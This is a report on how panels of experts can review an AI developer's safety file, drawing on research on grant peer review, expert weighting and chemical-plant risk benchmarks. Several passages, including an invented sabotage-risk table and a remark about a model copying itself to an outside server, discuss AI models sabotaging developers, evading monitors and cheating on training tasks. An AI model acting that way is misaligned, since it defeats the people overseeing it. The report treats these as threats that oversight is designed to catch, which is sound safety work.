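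Some experiments support adding specialist reviewers. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a trial in which a Spanish medical journal randomly added a statistician to the reviewers of some papers. The reporting quality of those papers improved by 5.5 points more than that of other papers, from an average starting score of 84.5. Giving reviewers a checklist made no clear difference. In a trial at three other medical journals, adding a librarian to check literature searches made rejection 14 percentage points more likely. Both trials gave papers an extra reviewer, so some of the effect may come from extra attention.

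The statistician, the engineer and the investigator know less about AI, so their overall verdicts on the system may be poor. The organizer should mainly ask them about the problems they were chosen to catch. Five people are too few for a reliable average score, but the panel's main purpose is to find different kinds of mistakes.

If the question were whether to fund the monitoring method, the organizer could replace the accident investigator with an engineer who would have to run it every day. The engineer might notice that the method raises so many warnings that staff would soon ignore them.

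The developer shouldn't choose any of the five reviewers. It should be able to object to a reviewer and give its reasons, because it may know about a conflict of interest that the organizer has missed. The organizer should then decide whether to replace that person and with whom.

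## Collecting and combining judgments

An organizer with five reviewers still has to turn five readings of a safety file into one verdict. The order of the steps matters, because a reviewer who has heard a colleague's score can no longer give an independent one. A reasonable order is:

1. The organizer writes down the question, the limit and the meaning of each score before anyone opens the file.
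2. Reviewers practice using the scale.
3. Each reviewer reads the file alone, then submits scores, probabilities and reasons.
4. Reviewers read one another's reasons and question them.
5. Each reviewer scores again in private and explains any change.
6. The organizer combines the revised scores, using a rule it chose in advance.
7. Anyone who still disagrees with the result writes down why, and the regulator or funder receives this statement along with the combined score.

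The organizer should keep the scores from both step 3 and step 5. Once the outcomes are known, it can check whether the exchange made reviewers' scores more accurate or only more similar to each other.

### Training reviewers

Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, ran an experiment with 75 public health professors. Some of them watched an 11-minute training video that explained each number on the NIH's nine-point scale, where 1 is best, and the difference between minor, moderate and major weaknesses. All the professors then chose scores for four short descriptions. For example, a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness should get a 5.

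Professors who had watched the video chose the right score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. They also agreed with each other more, with an ICC of 0.89 compared with 0.61. Experienced reviewers, who had served on an average of 19 panels, did no better than beginners. Without the video, both experienced reviewers and beginners scored the weaker proposals too generously, which would be dangerous when judging safety.

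But nobody in this experiment reviewed a proposal. The descriptions came word for word from the NIH's scoring guide, so the professors only had to remember which number went with which description. Judging whether a weakness is moderate or major is much harder. The two ICCs are also imprecise because there were only four descriptions, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

A trial with real proposals was less encouraging. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 42 reviewers at Norway's Foundation Dam to receive either a report comparing their own scores with the whole committee's or only general information about the committee. The personal reports did not bring reviewers' scores closer together. Reviewers mainly learn from such reports whether they are lenient or severe,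 and differences in leniency explained very little of the disagreement in the later Norwegian data.

Training may do more to help reviewers find mistakes. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers who used a self-taught package found more errors, but the benefit didn't last. A short session just before each review takes little enough time to be worthwhile. It will stop reviewers from misreading the scale, but probably won't make them agree about what a safety file shows.

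### What discussion changes

Most funding panels meet after their members have scored the proposals, and reviewers tend to like these meetings. Reviewers surveyed by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020) in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* said that discussion helped clarify differences of opinion, though some complained that members who had not been assigned a proposal contributed little to its discussion.

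The recreated NIH reviews that produced an ICC of zero also included meetings. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) studied the four panels, which drew on the same pool of applications. Three members of a panel reviewed each application in detail, and the others scored it after hearing the discussion. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

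| Scores compared | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion made members of the same panel agree much more with one another, but it did not make different panels agree. Two panels each gave one application an average initial score of 3.0, on a scale where higher scores are worse. On the first panel, the three reviewers had moved their scores to 4 and were announcing them when the chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was still a very good score. All three immediately changed their scores to 5. The second panel's final average was still 3.0.

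Some of the agreement within panels came from the rules. The NIH expects other panel members to score within the range that the three assigned reviewers announce, or to say openly that they are going outside it. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes each member's score as anchored to the announced ones. Britain's Medical Research Council has a similar rule, although its members score anonymously. According to its *Funding meetings*, members should stay within two points of the proposed scores unless they have spoken up during the discussion. Such rules usefully make dissenters give their reasons, but they also encourage shy reviewers to go along with the others.

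The drop in agreement between panels is less certain than it looks. Each panel discussed only the applications in the better half of its preliminary scores, and just 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. Because these had all scored well, the panels' averages for them started close together, and almost any change would have spread them out. Still, the typical gap between the highest and lowest panel grew from 0.7 points to 1.3, when it should have shrunk if reviewers had mostly been correcting one another's mistakes.

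An earlier Finnish experiment avoided some of these problems. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which scored the same 65 applications. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) notes that the two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

Discussion can still change who gets funded. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion* (Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) compared scores from before and after discussion at an American review organization. The average change was small, and longer discussions made little difference. But 10.0% of applications crossed a likely funding line when panels met in person and 12.7% when they met by teleconference, according to *Peer review of health research funding proposals* (Shepherd, Frampton and colleagues, 2018).

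One in ten applications crossing the funding line is a large share, because only 15.4% of those discussed in person ended up fundable. More applications moved down than up, so about a third of those that were fundable before the meeting were no longer fundable after it. Nobody knows whether these changes were improvements, because none of the eight studies that Shepherd and colleagues reviewed in depth, including this one, tested whether a procedure picked better research.

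An organizer should measure agreement before reviewers talk, because five reviewers who agree after an hour's discussion may be giving a regulator only one opinion, and the Spearman-Brown formula then no longer applies. Discussion is most useful for passing on facts. If one reviewer noticed on page 80 that the monitor was switched off during half the tests, the other four need to know that, but not what score the reviewer gave.

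### The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets experts exchange reasons without meeting. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it for military forecasting in the 1950s. As *Ideometrics* explains, experts answer anonymously, and an organizer sends everyone the average or median answer, the spread of answers and the reasons people gave. The experts then revise their answers, and the organizer can repeat the process.

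Suppose five reviewers of a developer's monitoring system give it danger scores of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 8. The organizer shares the scores without names, so the other reviewers don't know whether the 8 came from a famous professor or from the accident investigator. The organizer also passes on the reason for the 8, which is that the developer tested the monitor only against attacks its own staff had written. One reviewer checks the file, finds that this is true and moves from 3 to 6. Another already knew it and stays at 4.

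The Cancer Council of New South Wales used a version of the method in 2009 because most local experts on pancreatic cancer had applied for the money or had other conflicts of interest, a problem that is also familiar in AI. Shepherd and colleagues report that five researchers in the United States scored the ten best proposals over three rounds in 16 days. The council dropped the two lowest-ranked proposals after each round and funded the remaining four. The reviewers said afterward that more discussion would have helped.

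This shows that the method is quick and works remotely, but not that it picks better proposals, since there was no comparison group and nobody checked the choices against later results. Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure to conform. A reviewer who scored 8 and learns that the median is 4 may move to 6 without having heard a good argument. The organizer can reduce this pressure by sending out the reasons first and the scores only after everyone has revised. In a field as small as AI monitoring, the organizer may also need to paraphrase the reasons, because reviewers could recognize one another's usual objections.

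### Cooke's classical model

A simple average gives every reviewer the same weight, even one who is usually wrong. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis, weights experts by their performance on a test. Alongside the real questions, they answer about ten calibration questions from their own field (Cooke and Colson, 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). The experts don't know the answers to these, but the organizer does or soon will.

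For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. The numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

In an invented example, two experts estimate what percentage of sabotage attempts a monitor missed in each of ten earlier tests. The table shows how many of the ten true percentages fell in each interval.

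| | Below the first number | First to second | Second to third | Above the third number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Expert B was surprised four times, when one surprise was to be expected. The model measures the mismatch with this formula:

Mismatch = 2 × N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers in an interval and *p* is the expected share. The sum covers all four intervals, and an interval with no true answers adds zero. The mismatch is 1.50 for A and 6.22 for B. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were accurate would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives about 0.68 for A and 0.10 for B.

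Experts could avoid surprises by always giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. Suppose A's three numbers are typically 20%, 40% and 60%, and B's are 30%, 40% and 50%. The information score, which measures how much these differ from an even distribution between 0% and 100%, is 0.56 for A and 1.15 for B.

Multiplying the two scores gives 0.38 for A and 0.12 for B, so A gets 77% of the weight and B gets 23%. Expert B's answers were twice as informative, but this didn't make up for their poor calibration.

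The experts then estimate the chance that the monitor will miss more than a tenth of the new model's sabotage attempts. A estimates 50% and B estimates 5%. The weighted answer is 0.77 × 50% + 0.23 × 5%, or about 40%. Equal weights would give 27.5%. If the developer had promised to keep the model away from important code whenever this risk exceeded 30%, it would have to do so under the first weighting but not under equal weights.

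### Does weighting work?

Experts are often poorly calibrated. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the model from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, the weighted combinations of their judgments were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones.

Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favors performance weights. A fairer test would use the questions the experts were consulted about, but the answers to those rarely become known. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Performance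 weights lose some of their advantage in these tests.

In a draft paper, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that performance weights improved experts' point predictions by 43% compared with averaging their best guesses. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved them by 29%, so about two-thirds of the gain required no performance weighting. An organizer can get that part by asking for ranges instead of single numbers. Cooke invented the method and helped write all three of these evaluations, so an independent test would be valuable.

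The main objection for AI is that good calibration questions are hard to write. They have to be close to the real question, and the reviewers must not already know the answers. Experts on AI monitoring have probably read every published test of a monitor. Questions about older models may favor reviewers whose knowledge is out of date, and a new kind of system may have no similar systems to ask about.

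Other fields have a partial solution. Research Outreach notes that calibration questions often use data from official reports that are not yet public. AI developers have many unpublished test results, and the safety file's index would show an organizer which ones exist. The organizer could pick ten at random, so that the developer can't choose flattering ones, and ask reviewers to predict the results before seeing them. The organizer could also use tests that an outside team will run during the review.

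Even then, predicting how often a monitor fails in a test is a different skill from predicting whether a model will sabotage anything in real use. Also, with only ten questions, an expert with accurate probabilities would do as badly as B about one time in ten, and would then lose most of their influence through bad luck.

Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding", so a new review body probably shouldn't start with it. It could ask calibration questions from the start but give all reviewers equal weight until each has answered perhaps thirty or forty. Even then, weights should apply only to numerical estimates, because the accident investigator on the panel of five might do terribly on questions about monitors and still be the only one to notice that two safeguards depend on the same power supply.

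### When one reviewer disagrees

Suppose four reviewers each give a system a danger score of 3 and the fifth gives it a 9. The average is 4.2 and the median is 3, so the panel clears the system by either measure if the limit is 5. Should the fifth reviewer be able to block approval?

Some research funders give reviewers a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Supporters argue that when scores are averaged, unconventional work that only one reviewer recognizes as brilliant goes unfunded.

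Wang tested this idea on 10,625 submissions that the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference, had rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers, many of which later appear elsewhere and are cited. Wang measured each paper's citations after two years as a percentile among submissions from the same year.

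One very high score also raises a paper's average, so Wang had to separate lone support from general approval. Wang measured lone support as the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, minus the gap predicted by its average and number of reviewers. Wang then asked which papers each rule would have picked if the conference had accepted 10% more papers every year.

Papers picked by their average score ended up 7.75 percentile points higher than papers picked by lone support, with a 95% interval from 4.35 to 11.09. Papers picked by lone support ended up 1.12 points lower than papers picked by a lottery among the rejected papers, a difference that could easily be chance. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the usual bar for acceptance. Citations were practically the same for both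 groups.

The evidence against trusting a lone supporter is fairly good but incomplete. Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers. The reviewers had no golden tickets, and a reviewer with just one might save it for a paper that deserves it. Average citations may also miss the rare breakthroughs that golden tickets are meant to find. Still, a funder should probably give one enthusiastic score no extra weight unless that reviewer can persuade the others.

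A lone reviewer who finds a specific danger differs from a lone enthusiast for a paper. The enthusiast's score is an opinion about the whole paper, which the other reviewers have also read and judged. The reviewer who finds a danger makes a claim about one fact, such as "The monitor doesn't record commands sent through the backup server." An engineer with access could check that claim, and its truth doesn't depend on how many reviewers noticed the problem. If it is true, it may invalidate the developer's whole argument, whereas a paper rarely succeeds on a single strength.

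The consequences of a mistake also differ. A conference that trusts an overly enthusiastic reviewer may publish an unremarkable paper, but a regulator that ignores a correct warning may allow the release of a dangerous system. Wang's study does not show how often such warnings are correct, because it tested unusually high scores rather than unusually low ones, and its analysis did not use the reviewers' reasons.

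Giving every reviewer a veto can block many safe systems. If each of five reviewers independently raises a false alarm about 10% of safe systems, and any one of them can block a release, the panel will stop 41% of safe systems (1 − 0.9⁵). A panel of twelve would stop 72%, so under this rule, adding reviewers to make the scores more reliable would make the decisions worse.

A better rule lets any reviewer demand a check. The reviewer describes the problem precisely enough for someone else to test, and the panel gives no verdict until an engineer who doesn't work for the developer has tested it. If the test confirms the problem, everyone scores again. If it doesn't, the reviewer can withdraw the objection or explain why the test was inadequate. A reviewer who can't name a specific problem, even after careful questioning, keeps the low score, and the organizer averages it with the others.

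When nobody can test the claim in time, the regulator should receive the dissent alongside the combined score, with the evidence for it, the dissenter's estimate of the probability of harm and a description of the test that would settle the question. The regulator can then withhold approval until someone runs that test, or allow a limited release that doesn't depend on the disputed safeguard.

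## Estimating the danger of a design from its documents

Several times, organizers have asked separate teams of engineers to estimate the dangers of the same plant and then compared their answers.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran one such exercise from 1988 to 1990, on an ammonia store with undersea and underground pipelines. The eleven teams' results differed enormously, according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), but the organizers couldn't analyze the reasons in enough detail. A second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, set out to find those reasons between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives its final results.

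### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The plant stored ammonia, which is toxic, for a fertilizer factory. Its main tank held 15,000 tonnes of liquid at −33°C, and ten smaller tanks held 100 tonnes each under pressure. Ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline.

Seven teams took part, including Britain's safety regulator and several national research institutes. They read the plant's documents, visited it for two days and sent in questions, and every team received all the answers. The owners wanted the plant to stay anonymous, so the organizers invented its surroundings and weather. The organizers also left out any detailed study of staff and management.

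Each team worked through the same steps:

1. List the ways ammonia could escape.
2. Estimate how often each accident would happen.
3. Estimate how much ammonia would escape, how far the cloud would spread and whom it would kill.
4. Combine the frequencies and consequences into an overall risk.

The teams did best at the first step, identifying hazards. Some worked backward from an accident to its causes, some asked what would happen if each part failed, and some used checklists. Their lists differed in detail, but every team found the most important hazards. It helped that the plant was of a familiar kind, with past accidents to learn from. The teams agreed less about what "catastrophic" and "likely" meant, and readers of an AI risk report have the same problem with "very low".

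To make the later steps comparable, all the teams also analyzed an agreed set of eleven accidents. Six teams' estimates of how often these would happen differed greatly. For example, estimates of how often the arm for unloading trucks would break or come loose ranged from once in 270 years to once in 6.7 million years.

The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for seven of the accidents. "Danger distance" is how far the cloud would travel, in unfavorable weather, before it became too thin to kill 1% of the people who breathed it for half an hour.

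| Accident | Frequency, first estimates | Frequency, with common inputs | Danger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 | 43 |
| 20-inch pipe breaks | 103 | 15 | 13 |
| Main tank breaks | 100 | 50 | 19 |
| Ship's tank breaks | 248 | 248 | 154 |
| Ship's unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 615 | 19 |
| Truck's unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 | 3 |
| Truck's tank breaks | 153 | 3,100 | 7 |

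### Why the teams disagreed

Much of the disagreement had little to do with how pipes break. For the 10-inch pipe, one team considered 10 meters of it and others 900. One assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was always in use. The organizers then told everyone to assume 10 meters and 8,000 hours. With a typical published rate of one break a year for every 10 million meters of pipe, the calculation is short:

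10 × 0.0000001 × 8,000 / 8,760 = 0.0000009 breaks a year

That is one break in about 1.1 million years. The highest estimate was now only six times the lowest, but the organizers had picked 10 meters to make the answers comparable, so the new estimates weren't necessarily closer to the truth.

Across all eleven accidents, giving the teams common inputs cut the median gap from about 150-fold to 44-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining gaps as mostly between tenfold and a hundredfold, except for the truck's unloading arm. This is a little generous, because their figures show much larger gaps for the ship's arm and the truck's tank. The gap for the truck's tank even grew. One team's estimate rose more than 600-fold, although that team had already assumed the ten deliveries a year that the organizers gave everyone.

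One team listed four ways the truck's unloading arm could fail: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a joint is defective, or a worker connects it badly. Failure records existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of its total. Its final estimate was 350 times the next highest. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it may have been, but the other teams may also have been too optimistic, because a cause without data is easy to leave out.

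The seventh team counted the barriers to each accident, meaning the independent things that would have to go wrong before it happened, instead of estimating frequencies. It ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, while nearly all the other teams thought it the least likely. The number of barriers doesn't show how strong each one is. A reviewer who is reassured by an AI developer's "three layers of safeguards" makes the same mistake, unless the safety file also shows how often each layer fails.

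The six teams that estimated frequencies agreed much better on how to rank the accidents by frequency than on the frequencies themselves. For the eight accidents that all six rated, the ICC of the revised frequencies, on a logarithmic scale, works out at about 0.59. That is well above the Norwegian grant reviewers' level of agreement, but almost all of it comes from two accidents: failure of the ship's unloading arm, which most teams thought likely, and failure of the truck's tank, which most thought very unlikely. Without those two, the ICC is zero, so the teams, like the NIH's reviewers, could tell the extremes apart but not the cases in between.

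The biggest problem in estimating consequences was that teams interpreted the names of accidents differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the main tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof broke. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the largest contributor to uncertainty in the final risk, above failure data and models of how gas spreads.

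Teams also tend to underestimate how far apart they are. In a European exercise that Aniello Amendola described in 1986, eight teams estimated how often a nuclear plant's backup water supply would fail. Their answers differed by a factor of 25. The factor fell to 9 when they all used the same diagram of possible faults, and nearly to 1 when they also used the same data. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that each team's stated margins of error were much narrower than the spread between teams.

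### From estimates to decisions

Planners often use risk contours for the area around a chemical plant. Each contour is a line on a map joining places where a permanent resident would face the same chance of dying in an accident at the plant. Five of the teams drew comparable contours. For a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the average radii were 125, 530, 545, 565 and 1,310 meters.

Three of those are close, given how much the frequencies differed. The total adds up many accidents, so some errors probably canceled out. Gas also thins as it spreads, so a large change in frequency may move the line only a short way.

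The differences still mattered. The largest contour enclosed 110 times as much land as the smallest. Under the stricter Dutch limit for new plants, 1 in a million, the radiuses ran from 820 to 1,676 meters, so two teams would have allowed houses a kilometer away and three would not.

Dutch rules also limited how often an accident could kill many people at once, and the teams disagreed much more about this risk. For accidents with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the limit was 10 deaths. The teams' estimates ran from 20 to 2,000, so they all agreed that the plant broke the rule. The organizers had placed an unrealistically large population next to it. Regulators can therefore use very rough estimates if all of them fall on the same side of the limit.

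### Checking someone else's analysis

The ASSURANCE teams made their own analyses, but a reviewer of an AI system usually checks the developer's. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment in Central and Eastern European Countries* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes an exercise much closer to document review. Experts from countries that had recently joined the EU, or hoped to, reviewed an operator's risk analysis of a Hungarian plant. The plant handled sulfur dioxide, a toxic gas, from a wagon holding 54 tonnes, and also stored ethanol. The reviewers received the analysis and technical drawings, visited the plant and questioned the operator.

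Fabbri and colleagues found that opinions varied no less among people who started from the same analysis than in the earlier exercises, where people started without one.

Most reviewers accepted the operator's list of accidents and its estimates of how much gas would escape, but they disagreed with its frequencies. For the worst accident, in which another wagon hits the sulfur dioxide wagon and breaks it open, they put the frequency about 100 times higher on average. The operator rated a similar collision during a change of wagons at 1 in 10 billion a year, but four reviewers put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000.

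The consultant who had supplied the operator's frequencies objected that many of the reviewers' figures were unrealistic and probably not based on data. He may have been right, but the operator was hardly a neutral source, and the reviewers had no reliable database of their own to settle the disagreement.

Fabbri and colleagues plotted nine reviewers' results for a leak from a pipe joint, and two of the nine matched the operator's risk curve exactly. Those two reviewers may have checked every number and agreed, or they may have seen no reason to change the operator's numbers. An organizer can't tell which from the result, so reviewers should write down their own estimates of the main quantities before they read the developer's.

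The most worrying result concerns the operator's reaction time, which hardly anyone questioned. The operator said that its staff would stop this leak within 20 minutes if the gas sensors worked, and within 30 if they didn't. When the organizers later tried 40, 60 and 120 minutes, the estimated danger was far greater. With harsher assumptions about the gas's toxicity, the leak could have threatened people outside the plant. The estimate depended more on this reaction time than on the quantities the reviewers had argued about.

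Averaging could not have revealed an assumption that the reviewers all shared. Boeing made a similar assumption about how quickly pilots would react in its 737 MAX. A simple precaution is to change each important number in the analysis, one at a time, so that reviewers can focus on the ones that affect the answer most. In an AI safety file, a good number to start with would be the delay between a monitor's warning and someone stopping the model, since a model can run many commands in 20 minutes.

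### A hydrogen station that nobody had built

Hydrogen filling stations are a somewhat better comparison for AI than ammonia tanks because the technology is newer. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods Applied to a Virtual Hydrogen Refuelling Station*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues describe how nine organizations from seven countries assessed an imaginary station near homes, a school and shops.

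At first, each group used its own methods. Two groups sorted possible accidents on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Red squares mean the risk is too high, and green ones mean it is acceptable. One group put more than 20 accidents in red, while the other put every accident in green. Much of this difference arose because the groups had divided the likelihood and severity scales differently, so the colors made their disagreement about the station look greater than it was.

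The groups also disagreed about basic facts. Their estimates of the chance that escaping hydrogen would not catch fire ranged from 0 to 85%.

The methods varied so much that the organizers could hardly compare the results, so they defined four leaks precisely and asked only about the consequences. For one leak, an 8-millimeter hole in a vessel inside the compressor building, the participants agreed fairly well on how fast hydrogen would escape, with estimates from 0.83 to 1.37 kilograms a second. But their estimates of the pressure from an explosion ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, and 0.3 bar is enough to destroy an ordinary building.

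Ham and colleagues think the walls explain most of this, because pressure builds up until they give way. The organizers specified the hole, the vessel and the pressure inside it, but evidently not the strength of the walls. One company got 0.4 bar from a simple method and 12 bar from a detailed simulation. Across the four leaks, detailed simulations agreed with one another no better than simple methods did.

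### When the answer became known

Nobody can say which of these teams made the closest estimate, because the accidents haven't happened. Soil engineers can test their predictions more fairly by piling earth on soft ground until it gives way.

Hynes and Vanmarcke reported one such test in 1976. Seven experts predicted how many more feet of earth it would take to make a test embankment on the tidal marshes north of Boston fail. They had geological surveys, test drilling results and measurements from earlier stages of the work. Each expert gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, which turned out to be 18.7 feet. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the experts had been well calibrated and their errors independent, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Four of the seven missed even with ranges that were supposed to be 95% certain.

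Forty years later, Australian researchers ran a similar test at Ballina, where many predictions of how far a new highway's embankments would sink had been wrong. Kelly writes in *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise* that the researchers built a 3-meter embankment and invited academics and working engineers from Australia and abroad to predict how it would behave.

They also asked engineers for predictions about a shallow foundation on the same kind of soft clay. *Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone, 2017) reports that predictions of the load it could bear differed more than tenfold, and predictions of how far it would sink differed more than a hundredfold. The average and median predictions were also well off the measured values, so many of the engineers must have been wrong in the same direction. Doherty and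 colleagues think engineers need better tools for turning soil measurements into inputs for their calculations.

Specialists in more advanced technology can be just as overconfident. In a 1991 study, Cooke, the inventor of the classical model, asked ten space experts eight questions each about the reliability of space systems, using data they couldn't have seen. They gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time, so about 8 of the 80 ranges should have missed it, but 35 did.

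Engineers built the highway at Ballina despite the bad predictions. Kelly explains that they measured the ground during construction and changed their plans when it didn't behave as expected, which cost extra but worked. An AI developer can do something similar by releasing a model to a few users first and watching what happens. This method works for clay because clay usually sinks slowly enough to be measured as it sinks. It would also work for an AI model that makes more and more small mistakes, but not for one that behaves well until it copies itself to an outside server.

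### When predictions are good enough

Experts can do much better than this. Between 2021 and 2024, 21 groups from Europe and North America used computer models to predict how ammonia had spread in field trials from the 1980s and 1990s. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (Gant, 2025) reports that, with appropriate inputs, most models matched the measurements well enough to meet commonly used standards. Simple models could do as well as elaborate ones.

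Individual predictions could still be far off, spreading over as much as one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements at any given distance from the source. Groups that used the same model usually got different answers, so a reviewer learns less than one might hope from knowing which software a developer used.

This was also an easier task than a risk analysis. According to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III (JRIII) Model Inter-Comparison Exercise*, the organizers gave everyone a description of each release and the inputs needed to simulate it. They revised the inputs for one set of trials when some predictions proved sensitive to the assumed shape of the gas cloud at its source. The measurements had been public for decades. Participants didn't have to guess what would break, how large the hole would be or how soon someone would close the valve, the kinds of questions that had divided the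 ASSURANCE teams.

### What a new AI system has

Good estimates of danger seem to depend on a tested theory, a list of the ways similar systems fail, and data on how often they fail. For a new AI system, experts have little tested theory, an incomplete list of failures, and limited data on their frequency.

In ASSURANCE, the teams' estimates were closer together when established theory covered the accident. If the 20-inch pipe broke, ammonia would flow straight out of the tank, which a standard equation describes well, and the teams' estimates of the flow were within a factor of 2.3 of each other. The usual models didn't apply to the long supply pipeline, and the estimates differed by a factor of 11. Experts knew so little about spills from a ship's tank onto water that their estimates of the share of ammonia that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. The resulting danger distances ranged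 from 65 meters to 10 kilometers.

No equation turns a description of a new AI model's design and training into the probability that it will try to deceive its developer or sabotage something. Reviewers have to rely on test results and arguments, and METR found at Anthropic that careful people can interpret the same results in several ways.

AI developers know some of the ways that models fail. For example, models have cheated on training tasks and misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. The six pathways in Anthropic's April report are a reasonable start, but they can't be based on decades of accidents, as an ammonia checklist is. A more capable model may also fail in ways that no earlier model could.

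Data on earlier models help less than data on earlier pipes, because a new pipe is much like the old ones, while developers build new models to do more. A million safe conversations are also weaker evidence than a million meters of intact pipe, because every copy of a model shares the same flaws. A situation that makes one copy misbehave may make all of them misbehave at once.

Other parts of an AI system are more ordinary. Security engineers know how people steal passwords and escape from restricted computers, and a testing team can measure how often a monitor misses a known type of attack. Reviewers should therefore estimate each step separately and say what each estimate is based on. In this invented example, two reviewers estimate the yearly risk that a model will sabotage its developer:

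| Step | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 0.01 | Mostly judgment |
| Share that the monitor misses | 10% | 5% | Tests with known attacks |
| Share of missed attempts that succeed | 20% | 10% | Security tests |
| Successful attempts per year | 0.02 | 0.00005 | All three steps multiplied |

The reviewers' final answers differ by a factor of 400. More testing of the monitor and the security could reduce the gap by a factor of 4, but the factor of 100 in the first row would remain, and discussion is unlikely to settle it. A regulator who saw only the average of the two answers would not know about this disagreement.

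The regulator could instead fix the first row at a cautious value. If everyone assumes one serious attempt a year, the reviewers' answers become 0.02 and 0.005, which differ only by a factor of four, and further tests could bring them closer. The developer then has to show that its safeguards would be good enough even if the model did try to cause harm. This still depends on realistic tests, because if the model can invent attacks that the testing team never thought of, the monitor may miss far more than 10% of them.

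## Finding errors and omissions in a safety file

The reviewers of the Hungarian plant argued about accident frequencies and overlooked a reaction time that mattered more. Noticing such a flaw is a different task from scoring. Two reviewers can both give a system a 4 when each has noticed a flaw that the other missed, and a high ICC wouldn't reveal this. Detection is also easier to test than judgment, because nobody has to wait years for an outcome. An organizer can insert known flaws into a document and count how many the reviewers find.

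### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have run the best-known tests of this kind. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two weaknesses, and none on more than five, according to the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* (1997). Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

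*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, which they sent to reviewers over several months. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

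*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes the BMJ trial in which training helped only briefly. One group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third had no training. Two to three months later, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors in the second paper, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. About six months after that, the averages for the third paper were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustments. Even at their best, trained reviewers missed more than 60% of the major errors.

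Training had a more lasting effect on reviewers' verdicts. All of the papers were bad enough that reviewers should have rejected them. The third paper had nine major errors, and 91% of the home-study group recommended rejecting it, compared with 74% of the untrained group.

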